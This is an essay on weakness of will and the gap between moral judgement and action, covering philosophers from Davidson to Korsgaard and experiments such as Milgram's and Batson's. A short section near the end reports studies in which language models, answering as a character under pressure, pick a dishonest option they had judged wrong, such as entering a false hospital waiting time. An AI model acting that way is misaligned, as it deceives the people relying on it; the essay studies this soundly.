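P1 and P2 concern only unconditional judgements. According to Davidson, the weak person judges one option better in light of all her reasons but never draws the unconditional conclusion in its favour. She doesn't contradict herself, but she breaks what he called the principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She had a reason to keep quiet but, in her own view, no adequate reason to keep quiet *rather than* report, so she can't make sense of her own conduct.

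Few philosophers think Davidson's account succeeds. The detective may hold back because he expects more evidence, whereas the engineer has finished her inquiry. The American philosopher Michael Bratman described a man called Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how Sam can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he doesn't think so, that it would be best to abstain, and that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached the unconditional verdict and acted against it, which Davidson, much like Hare, has to call impossible.

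*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson has only rephrased the problem. It recommends giving up P2, which looks like the better solution. The philosopher Alfred Mele, for example, holds that the strength of a person's desire may not match her own assessment of what she desires, and that rewards which seem close influence her more than she thinks they should.

Someone who rejects P2 can still hold that judgements have a special connection with action. Without one, Hare said, failing to do what one thinks best would be no odder than failing to pick up the roundest stone in the vicinity. Judging that something is best may usually make people want it more without making them want it *most*. Davidson called P2 a mild form of internalism, but it is stronger than the claim that every moral judgement brings some motivation, because it also requires people to be more motivated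 to do what they judge better. Habermas, who holds that moral insight has only weak motivating force, has to reject P2. If P1 and P2 were both true, moral insight that amounted to a judgement about what it is better to do could never lose to another motive.

### Weak or unable?

If a desire can be stronger than a person's judgement warrants, it is unclear how a weak-willed person differs from someone under compulsion. The American philosopher Gary Watson raised this doubt in 1977. Suppose the engineer judged it best to report and could have resisted her fear. Why didn't she? If she chose not to, Watson thinks she must have changed her mind about what was best. If she underestimated the effort it would take, her fault was a misjudgement. The remaining explanation is that she couldn't resist, and then she seems no freer than an addict or someone with a phobia.

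Watson still thought that weakness and compulsion differ. A weak person gives way to desires she could have resisted if she had developed the normal capacities of self-control, whereas a compelled person's desires would be too strong even for those capacities. So if the engineer was weak, we can blame her only for having let herself become someone who would be unable to report on Monday. That is a problem for anyone who thinks she could have reported with the self-control she had. Watson's account also seems harsh on people who never had much chance to learn self-control.

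Wall (2009), in *Akrasia and self-control*, denies that someone who chooses not to carry out a judgement must have changed it. He argues that Watson relies on a principle about how evaluations carry over from one thing to another, and that this principle can fail. For instance, the engineer might think that reporting is best but have no settled view about whether it is best to spend the evening working up the courage. She can then decline to make the effort without giving up her judgement.

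*What is the difference between weakness of will and compulsion* discusses another approach, which sets aside whether a person could have resisted. On this approach, people are responsible for an action if they in some way identify with the motive behind it. Watson made a similar point in 1975. Someone who acts on an ordinary desire is trying to satisfy it, while someone acting compulsively only wants to get rid of it. A man who goes back a sixth time to check that the gas is off gains nothing he values except relief. If the engineer keeps quiet for the sake of her salary, she gets something she wants, so she is weak. If she keeps quiet only to stop feeling afraid, she is more like the man checking the gas, but most people would be slower to excuse her, which makes fear hard to classify on this approach.

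### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton views weakness of will as irresoluteness, so he focuses on people's intentions rather than their judgements. In a 1999 passage quoted in *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), he claims that the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions. The review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his more exact definition from 2009, which is that weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was supposed to defeat.

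The word "unreasonable" matters, because people often have good reason to change their plans. Someone might resolve to go running tomorrow because she knows that she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she broke her leg the night before.

Holton's definition covers some people whom Davidson's excludes. If the engineer has persuaded herself by Monday that a report would do no good, Davidson's definition no longer applies to her. On Holton's account she is still weak-willed if fear led her to reconsider, because her resolution was meant to withstand that fear. The philosopher Alison McIntyre adds that the traditional view creates a perverse incentive. If acting against one's judgement is always irrational, the engineer can avoid the charge of irrationality by talking herself out of the judgement. McIntyre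 thinks it is usually better to give in and remain clear-headed about one's reasons.

Not every broken resolution is a serious failing. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, he has failed to manage himself, but carrying on would be far more foolish.

Holton describes a real failing well, but Sam's case is puzzling even if he never resolved to abstain. He drinks while thinking it would be best not to, and Holton's definition doesn't explain how he can.

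### A resolution that fails on schedule

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie offers an explanation of why people sincerely resolve to do something and then predictably don't. He argues that people discount future rewards *hyperbolically*. A common formula for this is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the value a reward has for someone now, A is the value it would have if she could get it immediately, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply she discounts. The formula applies to costs as well. If k is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value when it moves from today to tomorrow. It loses only a twelfth when it moves from ten days away to eleven.

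Suppose that reporting burdens the engineer with dread and angry colleagues, which we can value at minus 60, on the day she does it. It also brings a good worth 100 two days later, when the regulator closes the unsafe lifts. She is due to report on a Monday. On the Friday ten days earlier, the burden counts for 60/11, or about 5.5, and the good, which is twelve days away, counts for 100/13, or about 7.7, so she resolves to report.

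| Days before Monday | Value of the cost | Value of the good | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 7.7 | Reporting |
| 5 | 10 | 12.5 | Reporting |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | Silence |
| 0 | 60 | 33.3 | Silence |

She has learned nothing new about the lifts in those ten days, and the report's drawbacks are no greater and its benefits no smaller than before. Both matter more to her as Monday approaches, but the drawbacks gain importance faster because they come first. By Sunday she prefers to stay silent.

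This reversal depends on the shape of the curve. Economists usually assume *exponential* discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage for each day of delay. On that assumption, the passage of time alone never reverses a preference, however patient or impatient the person is. If the engineer discounted by 10 per cent a day, the good would be worth 35 per cent more than the cost on every date in the table, and she would report. If she discounted by 30 per cent a day, the cost would always outweigh the good, and she would never resolve to report.

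The numbers are only an illustration. With these amounts, the engineer changes her mind only if k is greater than one third, and people choosing between sums of money in experiments usually discount far less steeply.

Even so, the model explains how the engineer can be sincere on Friday and still keep quiet on Monday without forgetting any fact or having an irresistible desire, a combination that is otherwise hard to explain. It also makes precise Socrates' remark that nearby pleasures look bigger, and shows why she would do well to book an appointment with the regulator while she still wants to go.

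But the formula leaves out her judgement. It gives each outcome a single value, whereas Davidson's puzzle involves both how much she wants to report and how good she thinks reporting is. The same figures therefore fit two descriptions of her. If her judgement follows the discounted values, then on Monday she thinks silence is better, so she is weak-willed in Holton's sense but isn't acting against a judgement she still holds. If she still compares 100 with 60 when she judges, she does act against her judgement, and P2 is false of her.

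In the model, the passengers' safety is also a reward that the engineer is waiting for. But she may think that she owes them a report whether or not she would enjoy the result, and it is unclear why that obligation should weaken when the result is further away.

Ainslie adds an account of how people resist temptation. They predict their future behaviour from what they do today, and make personal rules about what counts as a lapse. A drinker may see that if he has a glass tonight, he will probably have one tomorrow as well. He then has more to lose by drinking tonight, because a whole series of evenings seems to depend on this one. This is a plausible account of how people stick to diets, but it helps the engineer less, because people rarely face the choice of what to do about falsified safety records repeatedly.

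The model also applies equally to good and bad resolutions, so the same figures would fit a burglar who plans a break-in for ten days and loses his nerve at the last moment.

### When giving way is not a failing

A person's better judgement can be wrong. A burglar who backs out of a break-in may be weak-willed by Holton's definition, and also by Davidson's if he still thinks the break-in best, but the homeowner is better off for it.

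In *Justification and Application*, Habermas says that when someone resists a norm that others call valid, the resistance may be weakness. But the norm may also be false, and the resistance may express interests that the people who justified the norm ignored. He has to take this second possibility seriously because real discussions never include everybody, and powerful people can easily mistake their own interests for everyone's.

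The engineer's dread could be a dissent of this kind. It might be the first sign that a norm requiring people to report without a confidential channel is too demanding. But the colleague who signed the records is reluctant too, and he may be just as sure that nobody has listened to him. Reluctance can be a reason to reopen the argument, but it isn't enough to determine who is right.

Huckleberry Finn can't put his reluctance into words. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that every reason Huck can think of favours turning Jim in. Miss Watson never harmed him, and he could have paddled ashore and told somebody. Huck has only feelings against it. Jim calls him the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white,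 and thinks he has been weak and wicked.

Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but after what he saw there he could no longer accept that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't think that people should always follow their sympathies, though. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may be wrong to send the doctor away. The engineer has to be careful for the same reason. She eats lunch with the colleague who signed the records and has never met most of the passengers, so sympathy may well incline her to stay silent.

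Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) explains her view that people are praiseworthy when they respond to the features that actually make an action right. Huck can do that while believing the action is wrong. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call his case *inverse akrasia*, in which someone does the right thing by acting against his better judgement.

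Arpaly also denies that acting against one's judgement must be irrational. She describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily is restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she discounts all this whenever she reconsiders. If she leaves on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Defenders of the traditional view reply that her reasoning is still faulty, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both sides can be right, since a person can reach a good decision through faulty reasoning.

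Philosophers dispute whether Huck deserves the credit. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends him against James Montmarquet, who argues that Huck's action can't be praiseworthy because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck acts against his judgement at all. In a line Twain added to the episode for public readings about ten years after the novel came out, Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If he had no settled view about what was best, he couldn't have acted against it. He did break a resolution to turn Jim in, and before that he had set out to break a promise not to turn him in.

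Holton also thinks Bennett separates sympathy from morality too sharply. Huck treats Jim as someone he can trust and who can trust him, and this gives Huck grounds for thinking that protecting Jim is good in some way. In the version Twain read aloud, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake whichever choice he made.

The added lines are good evidence of how Twain came to see the scene but weaker evidence about the novel, in which Huck returns to the raft saying he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton suggests that by "wrong" Huck means only what his conscience calls wrong. That is possible, but a reader who had only the novel would probably take Huck at his word.

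Bennett thinks Huck gives up morality altogether because he can't imagine revising his principles. On Holton's reading, Huck keeps morality but stops trusting his conscience as a guide to it. The engineer need not give up morality or her trust in her conscience. She can ask whether her reluctance reveals a fault in the norm, and whether she could explain that fault to the passengers. If she looks honestly and finds none, she has no reason to think staying silent is wiser than acting on her judgement.

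## How closely does conduct follow moral judgement?

The engineer is invented, so we can stipulate that she judged reporting best and kept quiet anyway. Psychologists who study real people have to find out separately what someone thinks she ought to do and what she does. If the two differ, she may have been weak-willed, but she may also have deceived herself, reached a different judgement when she had to act, or never accepted the original one deeply. Most research on the judgement–action gap provides much better evidence of what people did than of which explanation is correct.

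### What a stage of reasoning predicts

Much of the early research relied on the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development Habermas drew on. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford that might save his wife's life. He scored their reasons and ignored whether they said yes or no. People at stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest, and people at stages 3 and 4 from other people's approval and the need for social order. Stages 5 and 6 make up the postconventional or "principled" level.

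Some early results suggested that people at higher stages behave better. Fraenkel (1980), in *The Relationship between Moral Thought and Moral Action*, describes a study in which 11 per cent of principled college students cheated in an examination, compared with 42 per cent of students at stages 3 and 4. But only nine of the students were principled, so the 11 per cent was one person. In another study, 100 sixth-grade children had a chance to cheat. Of those at stage 5, 80 per cent resisted, compared with 45 per cent at stage 4 and 22 per cent at stage 3. But 36 per cent resisted at stage 2, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats stage 3 as an advance on stage 2.

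In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the literature on moral reasoning and behaviour. Of about 75 studies, 57 found a statistically significant relation between the two. Blasi thought the evidence was clear for delinquency, where researchers compared young offenders with their peers, and weaker for honesty and altruism. He found little evidence that people who reason at the postconventional level are better than others at resisting social pressure on their conduct, although one would most expect it of them.

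A statistically significant relation can still be small. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes the correlations Blasi catalogued as consistently small. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo pooled the results of many studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between moral reasoning and behaviour. If half of a group reasoned at a higher stage than the rest, and half of the group behaved well, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 60 per cent of the higher-stage reasoners behaved well, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

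A stage score describes how someone reasons in general, not what she thinks she should do in a particular case, so this correlation doesn't measure how weakly moral insight motivates people. Of two people at stage 4, one may think Heinz should not steal the drug because the law forbids theft, and the other may think he should because marriage creates duties. If each did what she thought right, their conduct would differ although their stage was the same. The correlation could therefore be low even if nobody were weak-willed. It could also be high for reasons unrelated to insight, for instance if stable homes made children both better at reasoning and less likely to steal.

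Blasi knew this, and he urged researchers to say more clearly what they meant by consistency between judgement and action. He later tried to explain how the two are connected through people's sense of who they are.

### From "it is right" to "it is up to me"

In 1984 Kohlberg and his colleague Daniel Candee tried to link judgement more closely to action. They argued that a person's stage affects both her judgement of what is right in the situation and her judgement of whether she herself has to do it, which they called a judgement of responsibility. The engineer could be certain that somebody should report the records but think that the safety manager should do it.

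They tested this idea by reanalysing earlier studies, including one of the 1964 sit-in at the University of California, Berkeley, where students occupied the administration building to protest against restrictions on political activity. Norma Haan and her colleagues had interviewed more than 200 students. On the original scoring, 80 per cent of those at stage 6 had joined the sit-in, along with half of those at stage 5 and 10 per cent of those at stages 3 and 4. Students at stage 2 had also joined in large numbers, which did not fit the pattern of participation rising with stage.

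Kohlberg and Candee rescored the interviews with a newer manual and looked at whether the students thought the sit-in was right. Students at higher stages were more likely to think so. Among those who thought it was right, students at higher stages were more likely to have taken part. Candee and Kohlberg (1987) published a fuller reanalysis of the same data in *Moral judgment and moral action*.

The finding about students who already approved of the sit-in is the one that bears on Habermas, because they agreed about what was right but differed in what they did. It suggests that the gap between judgement and action is real, and that it narrows as people reason better. But the researchers interviewed the students after the event, so taking part may have improved their reasoning, rather than better reasoning leading them to take part. Someone who has just been arrested at a sit-in has had plenty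 of time to think about civil disobedience, and has a strong motive to believe that she acted on principle.

Sharon McNamee's 1978 study has less of this problem because she watched what people did. Students who had come for an interview met a young man who said he had taken drugs and was feeling terrible. The interviewer declined to help him. More students thought they should help than did, and those at higher stages were more likely to act on that belief.

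Some of the students who did nothing may have been weak-willed. But a student could also have thought "he needs help" and assumed that the interviewer was in charge. She would then have made a moral judgement without concluding that it required anything of her. Habermas allows for this, since he says that applying a justified norm to a situation takes a further judgement. Some apparent failures to act on a moral judgement are therefore failures to reach that further judgement.

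### Obeying against one's convictions

The best-known evidence that people act against their moral convictions comes from an experiment by the American psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963). He asked forty men from the New Haven area to teach word pairs to another man and to give him a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working with the experimenter. Twenty-six of the forty went up to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram had described the experiment beforehand to Yale students and colleagues, who predicted that about 1 per cent would go that far.

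The men in Milgram's experiment sweated, trembled and stuttered as they obeyed, and some had fits of nervous laughter. Milgram later concluded, in a passage that Blass (1999) quotes, that many of them felt they ought to stop but were "unable to translate this conviction into action". This is close to a definition of weakness of will or, if we take "unable" literally, of compulsion.

Their distress is good evidence that they had some motive to stop. It is better evidence than the engineer's guilt on Tuesday, because they felt it while still deciding whether to go on. It is less clear what they judged best overall. According to Fraenkel, almost all the obedient men said afterwards that they had done wrong. But by then they knew the experiment's purpose, and a person can, on reflection, sincerely condemn what he thought justified an hour earlier.

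The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews held just after some of the sessions. Many obedient participants explained that they had not believed the learner was being harmed. Some may have been making excuses, but others may have trusted a university not to let anyone get hurt. If so, they did not act against their judgement. Other participants may have thought the research was important enough to justify the pain, in which case they acted on a competing judgement.

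Kohlberg also interviewed some participants from an early version of the experiment. He reported that 75 per cent of those at stage 6 had refused to continue, compared with 13 per cent of those at lower stages. When he and Candee rescored these interviews in 1984, they again found that people who reasoned at a higher stage had been more likely to stop.

These figures appear in many textbooks, but they are based on very little data. Fraenkel says there were only six principled participants. Since 75 per cent of six is four and a half people, either the stage 6 group was even smaller or one of the numbers is wrong. Published accounts also differ on whether the comparison group included people at stage 5.

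Milgram's variations are more informative, because they involved many more people. When participants had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate, 70 per cent defied the experimenter. Nearly three times as many obeyed when the experimenter was in the room as when he gave his orders by telephone. When participants saw other people refuse, 90 per cent also refused. But when someone else delivered the shocks and participants only had to help with the procedure, 37 out of 40 continued to the end.

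People's views about torturing strangers are unlikely to have varied this much between versions. A more natural explanation is that most participants thought the shocks were wrong in every version, and the situation determined how easily they could act on that judgement. This supports Habermas's claim that moral insight needs help. But the variations may also have affected the judgements themselves. Someone who sees two others walk out gains some courage and also learns that two apparently sensible people think the experiment has gone too far.

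An experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, which Fraenkel describes, is closer to the engineer's situation. Customers in a discount beer shop saw two men walk out with a case of beer while the cashier was in the back. Only 20 per cent reported the theft unprompted. When the cashier returned and asked what had happened to the two men, the total rose to more than half. Latané and Darley did not ask the customers beforehand whether people should report thefts, so those who stayed silent may not have been acting against their own judgement. But the cashier's question got many of them to speak without giving them any new moral argument. Similarly, the engineer might have spoken up if a regulator had phoned and asked her.

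### Appearing fair

In 1997 the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published the first of a series of experiments that tested directly for self-deception. They asked each student to assign one task to herself and another to a participant she would never meet. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. They told her that she would choose in private and that the other participant, who did not in fact exist, would think chance had decided.

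In the simplest version of Batson's experiment, 16 out of 20 students gave themselves the better task, although hardly any of them said afterwards that this was the most moral thing to do. Batson then added to the instructions that most people think it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and he left a coin in the room. Ten of the next 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten got the better task.

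Ten flips of a fair coin would produce a result at least that favourable only about once in 93 tries. About five of the ten students should have won the toss, so about four seem to have lost it and taken the better task anyway. Those who flipped the coin also rated their decision as considerably more moral than did those who took the better task without flipping. The sample was very small, but Batson's group found the same bias in several later experiments.

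A student who loses the coin toss can decide that tails assigned her the better task all along, or that the first flip was only for practice. Batson tried to prevent this by labelling the sides of the coin, but the bias remained. It disappeared in an experiment where students decided in front of a mirror. Those who flipped the coin gave the better task to the other person half of the time. The mirror may have made it harder for students to avoid comparing what they were doing with what they thought they should do, even though a mirror is not a reason to be fair.

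Batson calls this *moral hypocrisy*, meaning the desire to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. He distinguishes it from cases in which someone really wants to be fair but a stronger motive overrides that desire, which are much closer to weakness of will. He thought he saw this second pattern when he raised the stakes by making one of the tasks involve electric shocks. Far fewer students flipped the coin. Most simply took the safe task, and many admitted that this was not the moral choice.

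Experiments by the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno support the idea that seeing oneself as fair takes effort. People who gave themselves the easier of two tasks judged this less harshly than people who watched a stranger do the same. But when participants had to remember a string of digits while giving their ratings, they judged themselves as harshly as they judged others. If making excuses takes mental effort, people whose attention is occupied should make fewer of them.

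This is a problem for Habermas's use of the bad conscience as evidence. A student who persuades herself that the toss was fair need not feel guilty, even if she fully accepts the norm of fairness. So the absence of guilt doesn't show that someone never accepted a norm. But the students who flipped the coin went to some trouble over a few raffle tickets, and it is hard to see why they would if fairness meant nothing to them.

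Some participants may have accepted the norm only superficially, since they had just read that most people consider a coin flip fair, and it would have been odd to tell a psychologist that they disagreed. The engineer, by contrast, has thought about her duty for weeks and would have to deceive herself about something much more serious than a raffle.

### Does studying ethics change conduct?

If people fail to do what is right because they haven't thought about it enough, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a study published in 2014. They surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors from other departments in the United States, and received about 170 to 210 replies from each group. They asked about voting, charity, organ donation, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters. They also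 checked voting records, and sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students to see who would answer.

Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others. The clearest contrast between opinion and conduct was about meat.

| Group | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Reported eating it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
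| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to think that eating mammals is bad, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat the night before. These group percentages do not show that any ethicist acted against their own views. The 40 per cent of ethicists who did not rate eating mammals as bad could in principle have eaten all the meat that the group reported, though they probably didn't.

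Even an ethicist who called meat-eating bad and then ate a steak was not necessarily weak-willed. People can think something is bad without concluding that they must never do it. She might have thought that eating the steak was only slightly bad and that refusing it was not worth offending her host. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that people generally aim to be only about as good as those around them. An ethicist with that aim could discover that everyone is behaving worse than she had supposed and see no reason to change.

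In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a version of the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on most matters. But these ethicists held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it, so the American result about meat may not hold everywhere.

Comparing professors can't show how studying ethics affects people, because professors choose their subject. Ethics might attract people who already worry about their conduct, and also people who enjoy finding exceptions to rules. To measure the effect, researchers have to assign people at random to study ethics or another subject.

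In 2020, Schwitzgebel and the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published the results of an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article defending vegetarianism and discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant, while the others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video on their topic. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the vegetarianism group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

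The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure stayed at 52 per cent among students who had discussed charity but fell by about a seventh, to 45 per cent, among those who had discussed meat.

This is the best evidence so far that moral argument can change what people do. It does not rely on the students' own reports, so they cannot merely have said they were eating less meat. They bought their lunches days after the class, with no teaching assistant watching. The students were compared with others in the same courses, so a change in the menu could not explain the difference.

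It is less certain that the *argument* was responsible. The students could have been reacting to a video of animals in distress, or to classmates who seemed to disapprove of meat. The same researchers examined this in a second study of 730 students. All of them read and discussed the article, but only half watched a film with footage of factory farms. The proportion who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film had no detectable effect on this. Among students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent. It stayed the same among students who had not taken the class.

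The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the class, so the film may have had some effect on purchases. But the reading and discussion seem to have been enough to change many students' opinions. However, nobody has yet separated the effect of the article's arguments from the effect of hearing classmates take them seriously.

The results for students and professors may not conflict. In the first study, the class reduced meat purchases by seven percentage points. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, the American ethicists were eight points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. Each of those two groups had fewer than 200 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey was also too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in the classroom.

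So moral insight can influence conduct even when other motives are usually stronger. That counts against reading "weak motivating force" to mean that good reasons make almost no difference. Many of the students who went on buying meat had presumably never accepted the conclusion. Some may have accepted it only while answering the questionnaire, and others may have accepted it but wanted meat more.

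It was also easy for the students to act on their judgement. A student persuaded by the article can choose the bean burrito from the same counter at about the same price, whereas the engineer might lose her job. Arguments may also not work as well on other subjects. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, describes the evidence that they change behaviour as mixed.

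### Language models as observers and agents

Researchers have recently put Blasi's question to language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 248 scenarios. In one of them, Dana can save her job by entering a false waiting time for a hospital. One prompt asks which option Dana should choose and why. A separate prompt begins "You are Dana" and allows only a letter as the answer. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model, picked the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but picked the false one in 20 of 32 runs when answering as Dana.

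In 19 per cent of scenarios selected partly for such conflicts, this model usually took the option it had judged wrong. The figure was 10 per cent when the scenarios contained no pressure. That difference was barely detectable, though a finer measure based on probabilities supported it. Three of the five models tested showed no detectable gap across the full set. In the other two, choices came closer to judgements when the model first reasoned about the stakes.

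Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that four models endorsed for a situation with the values expressed in their advice. Reasoning before answering made the match worse in three of the models. The two studies measure different things, so both results may be correct.

"Judgement" here means the answer a model gives fairly consistently to a question about a third person. Rewording the question still changed OLMo-3's choice in 30 per cent of scenarios. The model also reasoned before judging but had to act immediately, so part of the gap between judgement and conduct may be a difference between considered and quick answers. Neither study tests whether a model accepts a norm because it understands what justifies it, so a mismatch between judgement and conduct in these studies is not evidence of weakness of will.

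## What does a person's identity add?

Some of the Berkeley students who thought the 1964 sit-in was right joined it, and others went home. Better reasoning may explain part of the difference. But some of those who joined might also have said that they couldn't have lived with themselves if they had gone home. That remark is about who they were and has little to do with free speech.

Habermas counts "structures of identity" among the supports that moral insight needs. A person with a settled sense of who she is can keep to a principle after her friends stop approving of it, which she would otherwise find hard.

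### A self that can outlast its roles

In his 1974 lecture *Moral Development and Ego Identity*, Habermas describes how a person's identity can become less dependent on her circumstances. A small child has a "natural" identity because her body lasts through time. Later she acquires a *role identity*, and knows who she is by knowing what people expect of a daughter, a pupil or a friend. If she then discovers that some of these expectations are mere conventions, or that they contradict each other, she needs an *ego identity*, the ability to remain recognisably the same person when her roles conflict and when she has left some of them behind.

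The engineer's roles conflict. Her crew expects a good colleague to keep quiet, and the public expects a good engineer to speak up. If her identity consisted only of these roles, she would probably give whichever answer suited the people in the room. With ego identity, she can ask which expectation people could justify to everyone concerned, without feeling that she is no longer herself.

Habermas denies that anyone acquires an ego identity alone. In "Individuation through Socialization" (1988), he draws on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who thought that people become aware of themselves by seeing themselves as others see them. Susen's *Meadian Reflections on the Existential Ambivalence of Human Selfhood* (2010) treats the distinction between the "I" and the "me" as central to Mead's analysis. The "me" is the self seen from other people's point of view, and it includes the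 norms of the group. The "I" is the self that responds, sometimes in ways that surprise even the person responding. The engineer's "me" includes the crew's rule that nobody reports a workmate, so she feels the crew's disapproval before anyone else knows what she is thinking.

It then seems puzzling that anyone could stand up to the group that formed her. Mead answers that she appeals to a larger one, imagining "a higher sort of community" that outvotes the one she lives in. The engineer's might include the passengers, inspectors at other companies, and people who will ride in the lifts after she has retired. Habermas emphasizes this idea because the imagined community closely resembles the group whose agreement (U) requires. But its members can't keep her company, so Mead explains how a person can dissent from everyone around her much better than he explains how she can bear it.

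Habermas calls people morally good if they can still do under stress what they do easily when nothing is at stake. Many people argue fairly in a calm meeting but act less fairly once open conflict starts, and sometimes their judgement gets worse too. Habermas adds that acting against a clear judgement makes people anxious, and that they often cope by hiding from themselves the gap between what they judged right and what they were willing to do. Batson's students behaved much like this when they flipped a coin and then gave themselves the better task anyway.

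In the lecture, Habermas says that some identities make possible moral insights "more advanced than the action motives" they can mobilise, which makes identity look less dependable as a support. An engineer who has learned to see through her crew's idea of loyalty may still need the crew's approval. She has lost loyalty as a motive and isn't yet moved by principle, so for a while she could be worse at acting on her judgement than a colleague who never questioned that idea. Habermas also says that people usually fail to attain an autonomous ego identity. If people needed one to act on their moral insights, few would ever do so.

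### Blasi's self model

The psychologist Augusto Blasi, whose 1980 review set out the evidence on reasoning and conduct, offered his own explanation of the gap in 1983 and 1984. According to *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action*, theories like Kohlberg's already relied on the discomfort people feel when they act inconsistently with their judgements. Blasi kept the idea of consistency but thought that what people most want to be consistent with is themselves. In the engineer's case, his *self model* works like this:

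1. She judges that anyone who finds false safety records ought to report them.
2. She judges that *she* is responsible for reporting these ones. Kohlberg and Candee thought that a person's stage of reasoning largely settles this. Blasi thought it depends on how central morality is to her sense of who she is.
3. She sees that by keeping quiet she would betray something essential to herself. Her wish to stay consistent with herself gives her a motive to report, and she will feel guilty if she doesn't.

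*Identity as a Source of Moral Motivation* (Hardy and Carlo, 2005) treats moral identity as a matter of degree. Another engineer may agree with the whole argument for reporting but think of herself mainly as a skilled technician, and so regard the records as a problem for management. She has the same insight as the first engineer, but on Blasi's account she has little at stake in acting on it.

In this model, things can still go wrong at the second and third steps. Blasi allowed that people build their moral identities around different concerns, such as justice or kindness. An engineer who cares most about kindness may feel responsible above all for the colleague who signed, whose children she knows by name. A person can also restore consistency by changing her idea of herself. If the engineer decides that she has always been someone who picks her battles, she can keep quiet and still feel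 consistent. The wish for consistency therefore helps only if she finds it harder to change her idea of herself than to change what she plans to do.

The psychologist Daniel Lapsley, in his account of the self model, writes that only a moral sense rooted deeply in someone's personality can produce moral action or sustain the effort to live by moral commitments. The first claim seems too strong, since a man who rarely thinks about morality may still run after a stranger to return her wallet. The second is much more plausible. If the engineer does report, the regulator may take a year to investigate, and she will have to face the same colleagues every morning until it is over.

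### What a person could not bring herself to do

Philosophers have connected identity and action more strongly. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard defines a *practical identity* as a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a mother, an engineer or someone's friend can be a practical identity, and each rules out some actions. A person who violates her most important practical identities loses her integrity, and Korsgaard says she is then "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead".

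Blasi wanted to explain why some people act on their judgements, whereas Korsgaard wanted to explain why anyone has obligations at all. She argues that people can give up being engineers but can't give up all their practical identities, because they would then have no reasons to do anything. They need these identities because they are human beings who reflect on what to do, so in valuing any of them they also value their own humanity. Korsgaard concludes that they must value it in other people too. Many critics don't accept this last step, since the colleague who signed the records could value his own humanity and not care about anybody else's.

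Korsgaard's language also makes weakness of will hard to understand. The engineer kept quiet on Monday and carried on as usual on Tuesday. Korsgaard accepts that a person can briefly stop being herself and then become herself again, which makes small lapses tempting. One silent Monday won't turn the engineer into someone else. Ainslie's drinker reasons similarly when he treats tonight's glass as an exception, but he resists the glass when he sees it as the first of many. Identity may be best at preventing lapses in people who take a single act as evidence of what they are.

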